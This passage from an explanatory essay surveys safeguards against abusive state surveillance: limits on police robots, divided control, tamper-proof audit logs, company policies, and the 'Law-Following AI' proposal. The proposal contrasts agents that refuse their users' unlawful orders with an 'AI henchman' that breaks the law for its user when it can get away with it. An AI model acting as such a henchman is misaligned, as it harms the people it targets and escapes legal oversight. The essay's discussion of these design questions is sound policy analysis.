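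Physical force is hardest to undo, so Tokson wants strict limits on police robots. He thinks a robot should never use deadly force to protect itself, as a human officer may, because a robot is property. If a robot might have to kill to save a civilian, he thinks a person should normally control it directly. He would also restrict lesser force, because officers' fear and confusion help justify some of the force they use, and robots feel neither.

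### Dividing control itself

All these rules need someone independent to enforce them, so some safeguards aim to prevent any one person from controlling the whole system.

West Germany separated watching from punishing after the Gestapo had done both. In 1949 the Allied governors barred its domestic intelligence agency from having police powers, and the agency still can't arrest the extremists it watches. In 2013 the Constitutional Court applied the same principle to data, allowing intelligence agencies and the police to exchange it only in exceptional cases. In Xinjiang, by contrast, the police bureau that built the data platform could also detain the people the platform flagged.

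When agencies divide control, they miss things and can blame one another. Each part of a divided system needs a body that has to answer for it, to avoid the kind of confusion over responsibility found in Flock's network.

It also matters whether a decision needs approval from all of these bodies or only one. Suppose three bodies independently judge requests to search a surveillance database, and each would approve one abusive request in five. If a search needs all three approvals, fewer than one abusive request in 100 will succeed. If any one body can approve a search alone, almost half will succeed. Requiring all three also blocks some proper searches. If each body approves 95 per cent of those, about 86 per cent will go ahead.

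Cryptography can enforce such a rule by splitting the key to the data among three bodies, so that none can read the data alone. But if one ruler appoints the heads of all three, they don't judge independently and the extra approvals achieve very little.

Using several suppliers protects a government against secret loyalties in one company's software, but it also lets the government more easily replace a supplier that refuses an order, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

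#### Logs that outsiders can check

Barez and colleagues propose logs with a cryptographic proof attached to each use of the system, so that nobody can secretly change an entry. If an outside body kept a copy, an official who searched for a journalist would leave evidence that his agency couldn't erase.

Even a complete log of searches is useless if its entries are bad. American officers have defeated audits of Flock searches by typing vague reasons. The software could instead block any search that lacks a valid case number. This fits the argument by Sania and colleagues that developers should build safeguards into software because users can ignore those that depend on good behaviour. Officers could still enter the number of an unrelated case, so an auditor would have to check some searches against the case files.

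#### Limits set by companies

Suppliers can limit surveillance long before a law does, by refusing to sell a product or restricting how customers use it. In 2019 Axon, the largest American maker of police body cameras, decided not to add face recognition after its ethics board advised against it. But in December 2025 it began testing face recognition on body cameras with the police in Edmonton, Canada. Axon could do this without a vote by any legislature because the limit was only company policy.

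Flock's storage limits have the same weakness. The seven-day period is a default, and customers can choose a longer one. "We should not be letting companies decide how much privacy we deserve," EFF argues. That is a good reason to pass laws, but not to abolish company limits in the meantime, because even weak limits provide some protection.

#### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If AI systems replace officials, they could also take over some of the officials' power to refuse orders. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose that developers design AI agents to obey the law even when their users want them to break it. They contrast such agents with an "AI henchman", which is loyal to its user and will break the law if it can get away with it. They think law-following design matters most in government, where a leader could otherwise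 replace reluctant civil servants with henchmen. Under their proposal, the law would treat AI agents as having duties without giving them rights.

An AI agent of this kind might refuse to jail a politician without a warrant, or to search voters' records on behalf of a political party. It could refuse thousands of times without getting tired or fearing for its job. But it would enforce an unjust law as readily as a good one, so in Iran it would report women for driving unveiled.

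Law is often unclear, and a ruler can get a friendly lawyer to say that an order is legal. An AI agent that accepts any official opinion will rarely stop an illegal order, while one that relies entirely on its own reading of the law gives a lot of power to whoever trained it. As a compromise, the agent could pause in doubtful cases and ask an independent court, which would make it depend on the courts much as officials do now. None of these approaches will be reliable until developers can make AI that doesn't change its answer when someone rewords the request.

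### A government that ignores the rules

The most serious objection to all these safeguards is that a government bent on abuse can repeal the rules or ignore them. Hungary passed its face recognition law in a day. Barez and colleagues admit that determined authorities can force people to hand over data, ban protective tools and ignore audit results.

One answer is to give people tools that don't depend on the government's consent. Encryption is the most successful example. Barez and colleagues also want better software for disguising faces in images, and argue that even tools that work only some of the time make repression harder. But a disguise that fools today's software may not fool next year's, which can be run on old photographs. Such tools also leave individuals to protect themselves, and the people who most need them may be the least able to use them.

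The objection also leaves out most abuse, which falls somewhere between law-abiding and ruthless government. A working audit could have caught the American officers who used Flock to stalk their partners, for example. A government that wants to become authoritarian usually has to do so while judges, journalists and its own staff can still object. If there are rules, those people can point to a specific violation, and repealing a rule in public warns everyone else.

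Rules do little once a regime has escaped the checks on its power. At that point, the surveillance data and systems that already exist matter most. When the Taliban took over Afghanistan in 2021, they gained control of databases of fingerprints, iris scans and other personal details that foreign governments had helped to build. The old government's promises about how it would use the data no longer protected anyone. Only never collecting the data, or destroying every copy in time, would have been certain to protect the people in it.

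Deciding not to collect data works only before the data has been collected. Separating databases late is nearly as hard, because agencies make copies once they can share. Tokson likewise wants courts to act before an unregulated police system gains a monopoly of force in an area. The training of AI agents must also be settled early. While a leader still needs human officials, parliament can insist on agents that obey the law, but once agents have replaced those officials, the leader may control how they are retrained.

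Hearings, appeals and outside audits can start after a system is running, as long as its controller still has to obey a court, but they work better with some preparation. Sania and colleagues advise governments to decide, before trialling a system, what result would count as failure. Amsterdam's officials had test results showing that their fraud software did worse than the existing process, which made it much easier to admit the project had failed and shut it down.
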